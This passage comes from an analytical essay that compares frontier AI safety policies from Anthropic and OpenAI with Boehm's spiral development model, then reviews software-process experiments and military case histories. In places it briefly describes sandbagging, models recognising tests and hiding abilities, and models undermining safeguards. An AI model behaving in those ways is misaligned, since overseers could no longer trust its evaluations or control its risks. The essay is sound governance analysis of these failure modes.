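The promises also treat missing evidence in a way that Boehm would have found backward. Under the Incremental Commitment Spiral Model, a gap in the evidence is a risk that the developer has to deal with. Under the appendix, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information, which leaves it free to continue. Competition also has a different effect in the two documents. In one of Boehm's examples, the parties cancel their project when a better product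 reaches the market, whereas Anthropic's policy removes the duty to wait when a rival is close behind.

Anthropic replies that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

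The argument is coherent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent if every developer continues and 2 percent if they all pause to add safeguards. If one pauses alone and less careful rivals take its place, the chance rises to 9 percent. A company that cares only about the public's safety should then continue. But every company can reason this way, so the risk stays at 8 percent even though a joint pause would have cut it to 2. Now suppose that pausing alone would lower the risk to 7 percent, because the paused model was itself a large part of the danger. A company that used the same argument would then be excusing a risk it could have avoided. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and the company making the estimate has a commercial interest in the answer.

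Version 3.4 includes some protection against this. If Anthropic relies on such a comparison, it must describe the competitive landscape, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. These duties require Anthropic to disclose its reasoning, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept.

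In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants to slow down through legislation that would bind every developer, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This would address the collective problem directly, but until such a law exists, the company decides for itself whether to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an often critical commentary, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could succeed if the main need is careful operations, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

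The 2026 text is a weaker promise than the 2023 one. It may also be more honest, because the company no longer promises to pause alone, which it would not have done.

### The six invariants

The table applies Boehm's six invariants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts.

| Invariant | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out concept, requirements, plans and design together | **Partial.** Reports treat abilities, dangers and safeguards together, but for models that already exist | **Partial.** Tests take place during development as well as before release |
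| In every cycle, consider objectives, alternatives and risks, then review and commit | **Partial.** Reports must weigh risks against benefits; two company officers decide | **Partial.** An advisory group recommends safeguards; leadership approves or rejects them |
| Let risk decide effort | **Partial.** Riskier models call for extra analyses; regular reports follow the calendar | **Partial.** Safeguards increase from High to Critical, within fixed categories |
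| Let risk decide detail | **Partial.** The safety argument can start simple and must get stronger as danger grows, but this is a recommendation | **Absent at the top level.** Safeguards for High are detailed; those for Critical are still unspecified |
| Use anchor point milestones | **Partial.** Officers approve development plans with each report; no fixed review precedes a larger training run | **Partial.** High models need safeguards before release; a Critical finding halts development |
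| Attend to the whole system and its whole life | **Match.** Reports cover security, release safeguards and alignment, for public models and riskier internal ones | **Partial.** OpenAI plans a revision to join up safeguards across training and deployment |

According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework has at least the testing schedule and halting conditions that the third and fifth rows require.

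The frameworks match the spiral model least closely in timing. In Boehm's model, the parties commit to a larger stage before spending money on it, while both AI companies mostly judge a model once it exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal deployment. That is earlier than a review before release, but still after training. If a model first goes into internal use between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

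OpenAI came closer to the spiral model in August 2026, outside the text of its framework. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards on them and gathered more evidence of alignment. Boehm used prototypes in the same way, to learn from a smaller version before committing to the full one. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* does not call for this step unless a model reaches a Critical threshold.

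Effort increases with risk in both policies, but in large steps. OpenAI decides in advance which categories to track, rather than asking each time which remaining risk is the largest. A category must meet five conditions, including that the company can measure the ability in question. Dangers that don't meet them become "research categories". These include sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it could, and the ability to undermine safeguards. OpenAI promises more research on them and some responses, such as assuming the worst plausible result if a model may be sandbagging. Boehm would have seen a serious danger that nobody can measure as a reason to investigate further, so the research fits his approach, but under OpenAI's policy the largest remaining danger can still have no threshold.

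OpenAI leaves its Critical safeguards unspecified, much like the teams Boehm warned about, which specify the easy parts and leave the hard ones vague. OpenAI's rule to halt makes this gap less serious, because the company isn't supposed to continue until it has specified the safeguards. But the rule also means that OpenAI would have to write its most important standards while an expensive project was on hold.

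### Is a Risk Report a feasibility rationale?

Like Boehm's feasibility rationale, Anthropic's August report makes a written case for going ahead. It breaks its argument about the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings into eight claims and several sub-claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that existing safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes, or abilities changing suddenly with scale. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

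This document is more searching than those used in most project reviews. One of its claims is that the company's training processes are only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about. Several other claims support the same conclusion, so the whole case is stronger than that one. In Boehm's spiral, a team with a weak rationale goes back to rework its plans, but the company's policy sets no level of confidence below which it must stop. Under the policy, the officers judge whether the benefits justify the risk, so a large enough estimate of the benefits can make up for a poor safety argument.

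The report is also retrospective and covers models in use on a given date. It must include a section on future plans, but that section does not have to show that the next model will be safe to train.

### Who is missing from the review

Anthropic's review involves its staff experts, two senior officers, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the full report. OpenAI's review involves an internal advisory group, the leadership and a board committee, with advice from outside experts. Neither process includes anyone who both represents the people a pandemic or cyberattack would harm and can block the next step. The trust comes closest, but Anthropic ordinarily informs it after making the decision.

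Outside reviewers are a partial remedy. Anthropic must select them with the trust's approval, give them an almost unredacted report and let them publish their criticism. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they normally give their judgment after the officers have decided. In Boehm's later model, independent experts check the evidence before anyone commits. Anthropic says it may require outside review to come first in the future.

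Outside review is required when a report covers models past the research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for it. After November 2026 the first condition is hard to apply. Anthropic has declared the threshold met because of what it expects from future models, but in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it wrote that this model has not met the threshold. The policy is unclear on whether the declaration alone is enough to require outside review.

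Anthropic's recommendations go further than its practice. The company thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The review would then include someone responsible for taking harm to the public into account.

### Building features and discovering capabilities

A software team specifies a feature, builds it, and checks whether the product has it. An accounting package will not have a function that breaks into other computers if nobody asked for one. AI developers, by contrast, often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from test results and expert assessments.

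Boehm's reviewers can compare a design with its requirements and reject it before anyone builds it. Reviewers of a planned AI model have no design that lists its abilities, so they rely on forecasts from smaller or earlier models. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because it couldn't make those forecasts precise enough. By the time tests provide better information, the model already exists, and people inside the company can steal it, misuse it or put it to work.

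A clean test result is also harder to interpret for a model than for ordinary software. If a program fails to produce a required report, the feature is missing, but a model may fail a test of weapons knowledge because the tester asked badly. Better prompts or several attempts at each question can bring out abilities that a first test misses. Companies therefore promise "elicitation", a serious effort to bring out a model's full ability, and METR found such promises in seven of the twelve policies it examined. Unlike a software feature, a model that can recognize a test might also hide what it can do.

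Since October 2024 Anthropic has responded by committing to argue affirmatively that a model is far enough below each threshold, rather than running a fixed set of tests and treating a low score as safe. This is a better rule for discovered abilities, because a poor test no longer counts in the developer's favor. The rule becomes less useful as models approach the thresholds, and a company then has to decide what to do when it can show neither safety nor danger.

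### Comparison with established risk management

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) finds AI companies' risk management less systematic than that of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposes a framework with four parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The company first states its risk tolerance, meaning how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. It then translates that tolerance into measurable signs of danger and the level of protection each one requires. The paper recommends doing most of this work before the final training run, when changes are easier to make.

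The spiral model, version 3.4 and OpenAI's list of thresholds all lack a stated risk tolerance. Without one, two careful people can read the same Risk Report and disagree about whether the company should continue, and the policy gives them no way to settle it. A numerical tolerance would be hard to apply because nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, but it would still require the company to write down its estimate, which outsiders could then dispute.

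Twelve frameworks were graded in 2025 against criteria drawn from this kind of risk management, and their median score was about 18 percent. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was graded.

METR's comparison records only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague clause counts the same as a precise one. Six of the twelve companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. Anyone repeating the count would have to decide whether Anthropic's promise to delay still qualifies, since it now depends on competitors.

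### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that covers how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own published framework may be breaking the law. But the company still writes the framework, and a strict promise creates a heavier legal duty than a vague one, so companies have a reason to promise less.

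Companies can also keep the legal document separate from the ambitious one. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's specific thresholds for catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on risk tiers, deciding which systemic risks are acceptable, and reporting incidents externally. Readers who want to know what a court could enforce may need to look at these compliance documents first.

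The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This resembles Anthropic's promise, dropped in March 2025, to define the next level's tests in advance. The requirement suits staged development well, because a company can't plan a review for the next stage without first describing it. The Code leaves each company to decide where to draw the tiers.

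### Where the documents stop

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year and reported four shortfalls that no one could have found by reading the 2023 policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in its test of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Some tests had omitted basic ways of bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

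In three of the four cases, the company's response included changing or clarifying the rule. The new text allowed more time between tests, resolved the ambiguity about tasks and dropped the buffer requirement. Each change had a reasonable explanation, and Boehm would not have wanted a team to keep a rule that had proved impractical. But conduct that fell short of the old rules would have complied with the new ones, so a reader comparing the texts can't tell whether a company is improving its rules or lowering them to fit what it was already doing.

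Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but does not judge the decisions themselves. A company could pass this review by publishing every report on time and approving every model. Whether its officers would reject a model depends on how they weigh a bad result against a launch date, and the only evidence of that is what they have done in past cases.

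## Experiments, project statistics and simulations

The frameworks alone can't show whether working in reviewed cycles gives better results than writing a full specification first. The obvious test is to have separate groups build the same system by different methods, but hardly any organization will pay for a real project twice. Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First* surveys the few existing studies. Most set small exercises for students or compared finished projects that differed in many ways besides method. Differences in skill can also hide the effect of method. In a 1965 experiment, one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

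### Prototyping against specifying

Four years before he published the spiral model, Boehm helped run an experiment on prototyping, one of its main elements. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984), seven teams of graduate students built the same program, an interactive version of Boehm's model for estimating software costs. Each team's version had between 2,000 and 4,000 instructions. Four teams had to present a requirements document in week 3 and a design in week 6. The other three wrote neither and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave every team feedback along the way and rated the finished programs from 1 to 7 on four qualities.

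| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effort per team | 584 person-hours | 325 person-hours |
| Instructions written per person-hour | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Size of program | Larger | About 40 percent less code |
| Rated higher for | Functionality, robustness | Ease of use, ease of learning |
| Other strengths | More coherent design, easier integration | Less of a rush before deadlines |

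The prototyping teams used about 45 percent less effort than the specifying teams, mostly because they built less. The two groups wrote code at nearly the same speed. According to Kwan and Berry, specifying teams tended to accept a proposed feature because it only added a sentence to the document, while prototyping teams had a better idea of the work involved and postponed the feature until they had time.

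Team size explains part of the gap. Average effort per person was about 212 hours on the specifying teams, which had 11 members in total, and 139 hours on the prototyping teams, which had seven, a saving of roughly a third. The task also suited prototyping because much of it was user interface design. The prototyping teams did worse on robustness (how well a program copes with errors and unexpected input), which is the closest of the four ratings to safety.

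Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) later found that most writers accepted the experiment's main conclusion, that different situations call for different mixtures of specifications and prototypes, but that few explained how to choose the mixture. One rule, from the spiral model, is to choose it according to the risks. The experiment did not test that rule, because the researchers assigned each team its method.

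Benediktsson, Dalcher and Thorbergsson (2006), in *Comparison of software development life cycles*, compared four development methods using 15 teams. One was the V-model, a form of waterfall that pairs each design stage with a test, and the other three were iterative. They measured each project's time, quality, size and efficiency. There were twice as many teams as in 1984, but each method still had fewer than four on average, so one unusually good team could change the ranking.

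More recent experiments avoid this problem by studying individuals. Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *On Repeat*, asked people to build connected words on two Scrabble boards, one for nouns and one for verbs. Some had to finish with one board before starting the other, while others could switch whenever they liked. Those who could switch did better by 15 to 28 percentage points, although both groups spent about the same time on each board. People who had to finish with one board first tended to run out of ideas.

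In a second task, participants received a list of words and only had to fit them together. Again, those who could switch did better, and more often cleared the board and started over. A third task asked participants to find the best combination of a product's features. Switching helped when the features interacted strongly and small improvements could lead to a dead end. It made no difference when small improvements led steadily to the best answer.

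Kagan and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank over time and was small when people did the easier part first or when a strong part could make up for a weak one. Frontier AI seems to meet some of the conditions for a larger advantage, since design choices interact and a system's safety often depends on its weakest safeguard. But participants with a bad layout lost only time, and they switched without outside review. The experiments are good evidence that returning to a problem helps people search more widely, but they are not evidence about whether a gate would stop a dangerous project.

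### Early releases and defects at Hewlett-Packard

MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003), in *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, studied 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard, including some at a business the company was spinning off. The median project lasted 14 months and had nine people writing 70,000 new lines of code. They measured quality by how many defects customers reported per month per million lines of code in the first year after launch. They also asked how much of the final product was working when customers first saw a prototype.

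Projects that showed customers a prototype earlier had fewer defects. The completeness of the first prototype correlated strongly with the later defect rate (0.74). In the statistical model, showing the first prototype when the application was 20 percent complete instead of 40 percent lowered the predicted defect rate from 35.6 to 26.0 and raised productivity from 18.1 to 26.5 lines per person per day.

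Two other practices were associated with fewer defects. The predicted rate fell from 35.6 to 15.9 with design reviews, and to 22.9 with automatic testing of new code as programmers added it. Dividing a project into cycles was only weakly associated with fewer defects, and that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other practices. In these projects, the benefit seems to have come from what teams learned during a cycle. Safety frameworks also combine cycles with tests and reviews, and a company could adopt the cycles without learning from them.

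The figures are less certain than they look, because managers volunteered their projects, all from one firm, and the researchers dropped outliers and searched for the combination of practices that best fitted the data. Their published statistics imply that the final model of defects used only 20 projects. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a team with an easy project can show something to customers sooner. Kwan and Berry describe an earlier study of 29 internet products from 17 companies that also linked early customer feedback to higher quality, as judged by a panel of industry observers. That makes the association more credible, though the companies had to recall how complete their prototypes had been.

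### Cost overruns in flexible and sequential projects

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2005), in *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, interviewed managers at 18 Norwegian companies and analyzed 42 completed projects. They classed 19 as flexible, which included incremental, evolutionary and agile methods, and 23 as sequential. They took estimated and actual hours from company records, and measured each overrun with this formula:

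overrun = (actual − estimate) ÷ the smaller of the two

Overrun is scored so that a project that takes twice its estimated hours gets 100 percent and one that takes half gets −100 percent. Flexible projects had a mean overrun of 24 percent and a median of 1 percent, compared with 55 and 60 percent for sequential projects. The means differed by a little over half a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call a medium effect, and chance alone was unlikely to have produced the difference in medians. Flexible projects also had smaller delays on average, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

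Sequential and flexible projects were similar in size and estimation methods, and managers reported that they delivered on average 106 percent of the planned functions, so these factors do not explain the difference in results. New technology is a more serious confounder. Managers of sequential projects blamed it for poor estimates in 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for flexible projects, so the sequential projects may have been harder to begin with.

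The type of client mattered as well.

| Mean overrun in hours | Flexible | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Private client | −2% | 40% |
| Public client | 58% | 74% |

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen suspect that flexible methods depend on a competent client who answers questions quickly. If so, these methods may manage risks to the public less well than risks to the project, because no one represents the public in this way in an AI company's review.

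Averages also hide the worst cases, which matter most for safety. In the published data, 13 of the 23 sequential projects overran by more than half, compared with three of the 19 flexible ones. But the largest overrun was in a flexible project, which took 5,631 hours against an estimate of 1,932. A method can improve the typical result without removing the extreme ones. The researchers also left out two abandoned projects, so the comparison excludes the clearest failures.

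*Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects* (Jørgensen, 2018) used a larger survey to examine whether iteration still works on big projects. Agile methods deliver software in short cycles with frequent client feedback. The survey collected usable answers about 101 projects from people at a seminar in Oslo. Respondents judged their own project's benefits, cost control and timekeeping, and a project counted as acceptable only if all three were.

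| Budget | Agile | Partly agile | Not agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 72% acceptable | 60% | 60% |
| €1 million to €10 million | 46% | 40% | 0% |
| Over €10 million | 67% | 60% | 0% |

The zeros come from only nine projects. If a quarter of all such projects were acceptable, a sample of nine would still contain no acceptable ones about 8 percent of the time. The ratings were also subjective, with clients considering 66 percent of projects acceptable and suppliers only 46 percent. Jørgensen called the results exploratory, but they do count against the common belief that iteration suits only small projects.

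The method labels in all these comparisons are imprecise. Zelkowitz (1988) studied 13 NASA projects and concluded that the waterfall model was "not very realistic" as a description of practice. At Hewlett-Packard, the detailed design was on average only 20 percent complete when programmers started coding. A "sequential" project may therefore have included much iteration, which would make the true difference between the methods harder to detect.

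Other NASA figures support spending money on early study before committing to a solution. Among 25 projects that Kwan and Berry discuss, overruns reached 165 percent where early study took about 4 percent of the development cost, and fell as low as 20 percent where it took 23 percent. Early study may have exposed mistakes, or it may have only made the estimates more realistic. Waterfall and spiral teams both do such study, so the figures don't support one approach over the other, but they do support starting a review before a larger training run rather than after the model exists.

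### A simulated missile program

A simulation can run the same project twice, which would be too expensive with a real one. Dillard and Ford (2007), in *From Amorphous to Defined*, simulated a weapons project this way after the Pentagon had made spiral development its preferred way of acquiring equipment. They based their model on the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that the US Army had developed in a single step. Dillard had been one of its managers and supplied the data, which included 30 requirements, eight new technologies, about 200 components and 3,500 missiles.

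The simulation has separate phases for requirements, technologies, component design, manufacturing and user testing. In each phase, staff complete work, check it and send some of it back for correction, but they miss some faults, which cause further faults in later phases. The simulated Javelin cost $722 million, close to the real cost of about $700 million. Dillard and Ford then created a slightly less successful version, which met 91 percent of its requirements, and ran it both in one step and in three equal blocks.

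| | Single step | Spiral (three blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement met | Week 470 | Week 397 |
| Maximum requirements met | Week 518 | Week 762 |
| Development cost | $719 million | $1,555 million |
| Requirements met by week 518 | 91% | 18% |
| Requirements met in the end | 91% | 91% |

The spiral version delivered something useful 73 weeks sooner, because its first block was smaller. It then took 244 weeks longer to finish and cost more than twice as much. The 18 percent figure depends heavily on the deadline, because the spiral version meets its requirements in jumps and week 518 falls between two jumps.

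Two features of the model produce most of the extra time and cost. First, every phase includes start-up work and reviews, which do not directly meet any requirements. A single-step project has five phases and a three-block project has 15, so the three-block project does this work three times as often. Second, the model charges staff to the project for as long as they have work, so the extra work adds cost.

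The blocks also overlap. Requirements work on the third block can't start until the first two blocks have finished theirs, more than three years into the project. The first two blocks are still running at that point and total staff is fixed, so all three compete for the same developers and managers. Managers also have to coordinate each pair of phases that run at the same time, which means six pairs when four phases are active and 28 when eight are.

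Adding staff helped only where they were scarce. More developers brought the second block forward but barely changed the timing of the first. Bringing the third forward also required more project managers. AI companies could face a similar problem if they hire researchers faster than people who can test and review models, since the same few reviewers would have to check every new model.

The model includes almost none of the benefit of learning from earlier blocks. Dillard and Ford assumed that working in blocks would not change how many faults staff made or missed, which is why both versions end at 91 percent. The simulated project also keeps all 30 requirements, so staff can't drop any that the first block shows to be unnecessary. The model therefore excludes savings like TRW's, which came after a prototype showed that users would accept a slower response.

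The simulation also divides the requirements and technologies evenly among the blocks, whatever their risk. Boehm would have called this a spiral look-alike. Dillard and Ford acknowledge that their results concern work deliberately put off to later blocks, and they describe the values as relative, "not predictions". The simulation is best read as an estimate of the disadvantage of dividing a fixed job into parts.

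Staged capability development would have some of the same drawbacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose that developing a model takes 12 months in total and each review takes two. Development in one step would take 14 months, while four smaller steps, each followed by a review, would take 20. The company could get back to 14 months by starting each new step while the previous one is under review. But this would weaken the reviews as a gate, because the company would work on each new step for two months before learning whether it should have started.

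Dillard and Ford's simulation treats all delay as a loss because the Army wanted its missile soon. Staged capability development, however, is partly meant to leave time between steps for people to find problems and add safeguards. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, which Dillard and Ford did not try to model.

### Which products suit increments

Dillard and Ford (2007), in *Too Little Too Soon*, also list traits that might make a product a poor candidate for incremental development. The list, introduced with "we speculate", is their judgment and not a result of the simulation. The last column applies the list to AI models.

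| Trait | Why increments might fit badly | Do AI models share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible to change once built | Nobody puts up a skyscraper in successive versions | **Mostly no.** Companies retrain and update models, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied |
| All-or-nothing requirements | The hardest one sets the length of the project, so dividing it saves little time | **Partly.** Usefulness grows by degrees, but a safeguard may have to hold completely |
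| Human lives aboard | Variations can interact unpredictably, and approval takes a long time | **Not literally.** The people at risk are mostly elsewhere |
| Heavy maintenance | Every version in service needs its own training and support | **Partly.** Copies cost little, but every version needs its own safety tests |

Dillard and Ford thought incremental development suited products that are easy to change, cost almost nothing to copy and can be improved gradually. AI models fit all three descriptions well. They thought it also suited urgent needs, such as protection against roadside bombs, where people would die waiting for a complete product. An AI company racing a competitor also has an urgent deadline, but missing it is mainly a project risk.

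Network security is one of their examples of an all-or-nothing requirement. A company may still lose its model even if its security stops 90 percent of attempts to steal it, whereas a model that is 90 percent as useful as planned can still be a good product. The company can therefore develop the model's usefulness in increments, but it may need to complete some safeguards before the first risky step.

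The answer to the question about human lives is the least reliable, because Dillard and Ford were thinking of the user's safety. They considered uncrewed aircraft and cave-exploring robots well suited to rapid experiments because a failure would not endanger the operator. By that standard, an AI model is an excellent candidate. The answer could be the opposite if the standard included people outside the project, as it would for a new medicine that affects public health.

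### The harm that nobody measured

All these studies concern cost, schedule, output or ordinary quality. None measured rare catastrophic harm, and a study of similar design could hardly do so. Suppose one project in 1,000 ends in catastrophe under one method and one in 2,000 under another. Researchers would need about 47,000 projects under each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The studies described above covered fewer than 300 software projects and team exercises in total.

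Ordinary defects might serve as a substitute if they had the same causes as disasters. This is plausible for some AI failures, since a fault in a monitoring system could let a dangerous action through. But a dangerous capability need not be a defect. A model that helps someone make a weapon may be doing what its training rewarded, which is answering difficult technical questions well. Customers would have no reason to report that capability as a fault, so it would never appear in data like Hewlett-Packard's.

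Records of where engineers caught serious faults provide somewhat closer evidence. Kwan and Berry describe a British system that gives the safe limits for flying helicopters from ships. Its engineers wrote a mathematical specification and proved it consistent. That work found 16 percent of all faults with 2.5 percent of the effort, while unit tests found about the same share with 25 percent. Tests of the whole system found another 21.5 percent, and most of those faults came from mistakes in the requirements, which the proofs had not caught. AI developers lack precise requirements, so they have nothing comparable to check before training begins.

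## Case histories: iteration on military and life-critical systems that worked

Unlike student programs and word games, some systems built iteratively could kill people if they failed. These include nuclear warning software and spacecraft. Their histories show what else the teams did to keep them safe.

### A missile-warning system

In June 1987 the US Air Force hired TRW to replace the system that showed missile warnings to the country's leaders and nuclear commanders, a project called the Command Center Processing and Display System Replacement (CCPDS-R). Errors at the American warning center had already produced false reports of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980.

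*Incremental Software Test Approach for DoD-STD-2167A Ada Projects* (Springman, 1990) describes TRW's work 24 months into a 40-month schedule for the first of three subsystems. TRW was building that subsystem, which had about 360,000 lines of code and 2,000 requirements, for a fixed price. The company wrote it in Ada, a programming language TRW at first considered a very serious risk, according to *Requirements Analysis for Large Ada Programs* (Grauling, 1989).

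TRW divided the work into increments called builds. The first builds contained the foundation, including the message-passing software and a skeleton of the whole system with its programs and connections in place. The parts that were more likely to change came later. A mistake in the foundation would have forced expensive changes throughout the system, so TRW addressed that risk first.

Contractors usually presented slides at a preliminary design review, but TRW had to show working software. Royce reports in *Reliable, Reusable Ada Components For Constructing Large, Distributed Multi-Task Networks* that the demonstration ran 130 tasks connected by 450 interfaces. A loose blog summary, *project organization* (2021), puts the first architecture baseline at about month 13, roughly a third of the way through the schedule. Reviewers could therefore see whether the design worked while TRW could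 still change it cheaply.

TRW also separated development from acceptance. Developers tested their own parts, and a team of three or four people then combined the parts into a working build, usually within two months. An independent organization was responsible for the formal tests, which followed government-approved plans and procedures, though developers ran the simplest ones themselves while testers and the customer watched.

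TRW spread the formal tests across the builds because leaving them all until the end would have been risky for both sides. It planned to verify 1,398 of 1,973 requirements before the final test of the complete system. By month 24 it had verified 228, or 12 percent of the total, and was about six weeks behind its plan for formal tests. Counting verified requirements let managers see the delay well before the deadline.

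Royce later reported that the CCPDS-R project finished on time and within budget. That is a good result for project risk, but it doesn't show that the warning system would work in a nuclear attack, and no such attack has tested it.

The account also comes from people who promoted the method. Boehm called CCPDS-R the best documented of several successful large aerospace spirals, and its process was a forerunner of one he helped develop. Royce later worked for Rational, whose programming tools TRW used on the project. In InformIT's *Improving Software Economics, Part 4 of 7*, he describes Rational's efforts to move the software industry away from the waterfall model.

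### The Space Shuttle's flight software

IBM wrote the Space Shuttle's main flight software between 1977 and 1980. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, count 17 iterations over 31 months, or about eight weeks each. Their history also covers several other military and life-critical systems.

| Project | Iterations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TRW missile defense software, from 1972 | Five; the first tracked a single object | Complete after a few years |
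| Command system for the first Trident submarine, from 1972 | Four, of about six months each | Iteration was "a key success factor" |
| Navy helicopter-to-ship weapon system, mid-1970s | 45, of one month each | Every delivery on time and under budget |
| Space Shuttle flight software, 1977–1980 | 17, of about eight weeks each | A "major" success |
| Canadian air traffic control, early 1990s | Six months each | Success after nearly failing with a waterfall approach |

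The shuttle's engineers considered the waterfall model ideal but couldn't follow it strictly because the requirements kept changing, so they applied it to small pieces of the software in turn. The Trident and missile defense teams wrote substantial specifications before they started iterating. These projects support combining iteration with planning. They are weaker evidence for Boehm's further rule that the largest remaining risk should determine what happens next, though the Canadian team did work that way.

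The early iterations of the shuttle's software ran on the ground, where a fault could not hurt a crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, described the checks before a flight. Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections, then the complete system. A separate group then tested the software as a customer would, to find faults. Engineers treated any error at this stage as serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman counted only about six such errors. Some managers had proposed cutting the tests because the software had such a good record, but he argued that NASA should refuse.

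These checks still missed a fault. Shortly before the first planned launch in April 1981, the backup computer failed to synchronize with the four main ones. Engineers traced the problem to a timing error that had a 1-in-67 chance of appearing each time they started the main computers. NASA postponed the launch by two days, which was safe because the shuttle was still on the ground. An AI company has a similar option if it can switch a model off before it does anything irreversible, but not if someone has already stolen a copy.

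### Predator drones and submarine sonar

*Using Spiral Development to Reduce Acquisition Cycle Times* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2008) compares case studies of five programs to show the benefits and difficulties of spiral development for the military. The programs were two drones, a submarine sonar upgrade, a warship and a commercial satellite program that was not formally a spiral. The study has no control group, and Gansler was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer when it made evolutionary acquisition its preferred strategy in October 2000.

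Gansler and colleagues use "spiral" for a process in which the military fields a basic system quickly and improves it in later blocks. They acknowledge that the first version will be "less than fully tested". People depend on these early products, and their experience guides the next block, whereas at TRW and IBM most of the iteration took place before anyone relied on the product.

The Predator was an inexpensive reconnaissance drone that could circle over a target for 24 hours. Development began in November 1993, and it was flying missions over Bosnia by July 1995, about 18 months after the first contract. The first aircraft had no radar that could see through clouds, so they had to fly low. Two were lost, one to enemy fire and one to mechanical failure. In 1996 the program added a radar that let the aircraft fly higher, and the Predator entered full production in August 1997.

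Gansler and colleagues considered the program ideal for spiral development. The first design was simple and stable, its technologies were mature, and operators could talk directly to designers. The Air Force also limited the price of a fully equipped aircraft to $5 million, which made designers choose between features and made it acceptable to lose an aircraft with nobody aboard.

The Predator program let acceptance and use overlap. After Bosnia, the Air Force skipped the usual development and demonstration phase and produced the aircraft while still testing it. In 2001 the Pentagon's operational test office found the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable, six years after its first missions. Commanders still found it valuable. Early fielding may have been the better choice for a tool that they could use with its flaws in mind, but it meant that a failed test could no longer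 prevent the aircraft's use.

The Predator was designed to take pictures but later carried missiles, and the United States used the Predator family for attacks in several countries. The case study measures lost aircraft, prices and performance but not harm to people on the ground, which is another example of the gap between project risk and public harm. The drone's change of purpose also shows why permission for one stage of capability should not automatically extend to the next, since a review of a camera drone would not have covered most of the dangers of an armed one.

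The submarine program is called Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI. In the mid-1990s the US Navy was losing its advantage in detecting other submarines by sound. A custom sonar system would have cost an estimated $1.5 billion to develop and $90 million per submarine. The Navy instead replaced three older systems with one built from commercial computers, and planned to update the software every year and the hardware every two years.

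By 2004, after six years, the system could process ten times as much data, and its hardware cost per unit of computing had fallen by 86 percent. That is a halving about every two years, roughly the pace at which commercial chips were improving anyway. The method mainly let the Navy benefit from that progress. In a year-long trial on four submarines, the system needed no maintenance.

A-RCI suited frequent updates because the Navy could change the computers without redesigning the submarine. The system was modular, so engineers could replace a part and focus their tests on it and its connections. An AI company can update a filter or a monitoring tool in this way. Retraining the model is different because the same weights support many abilities, so a change meant to improve one can affect others.

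### Fixed acceptance rules

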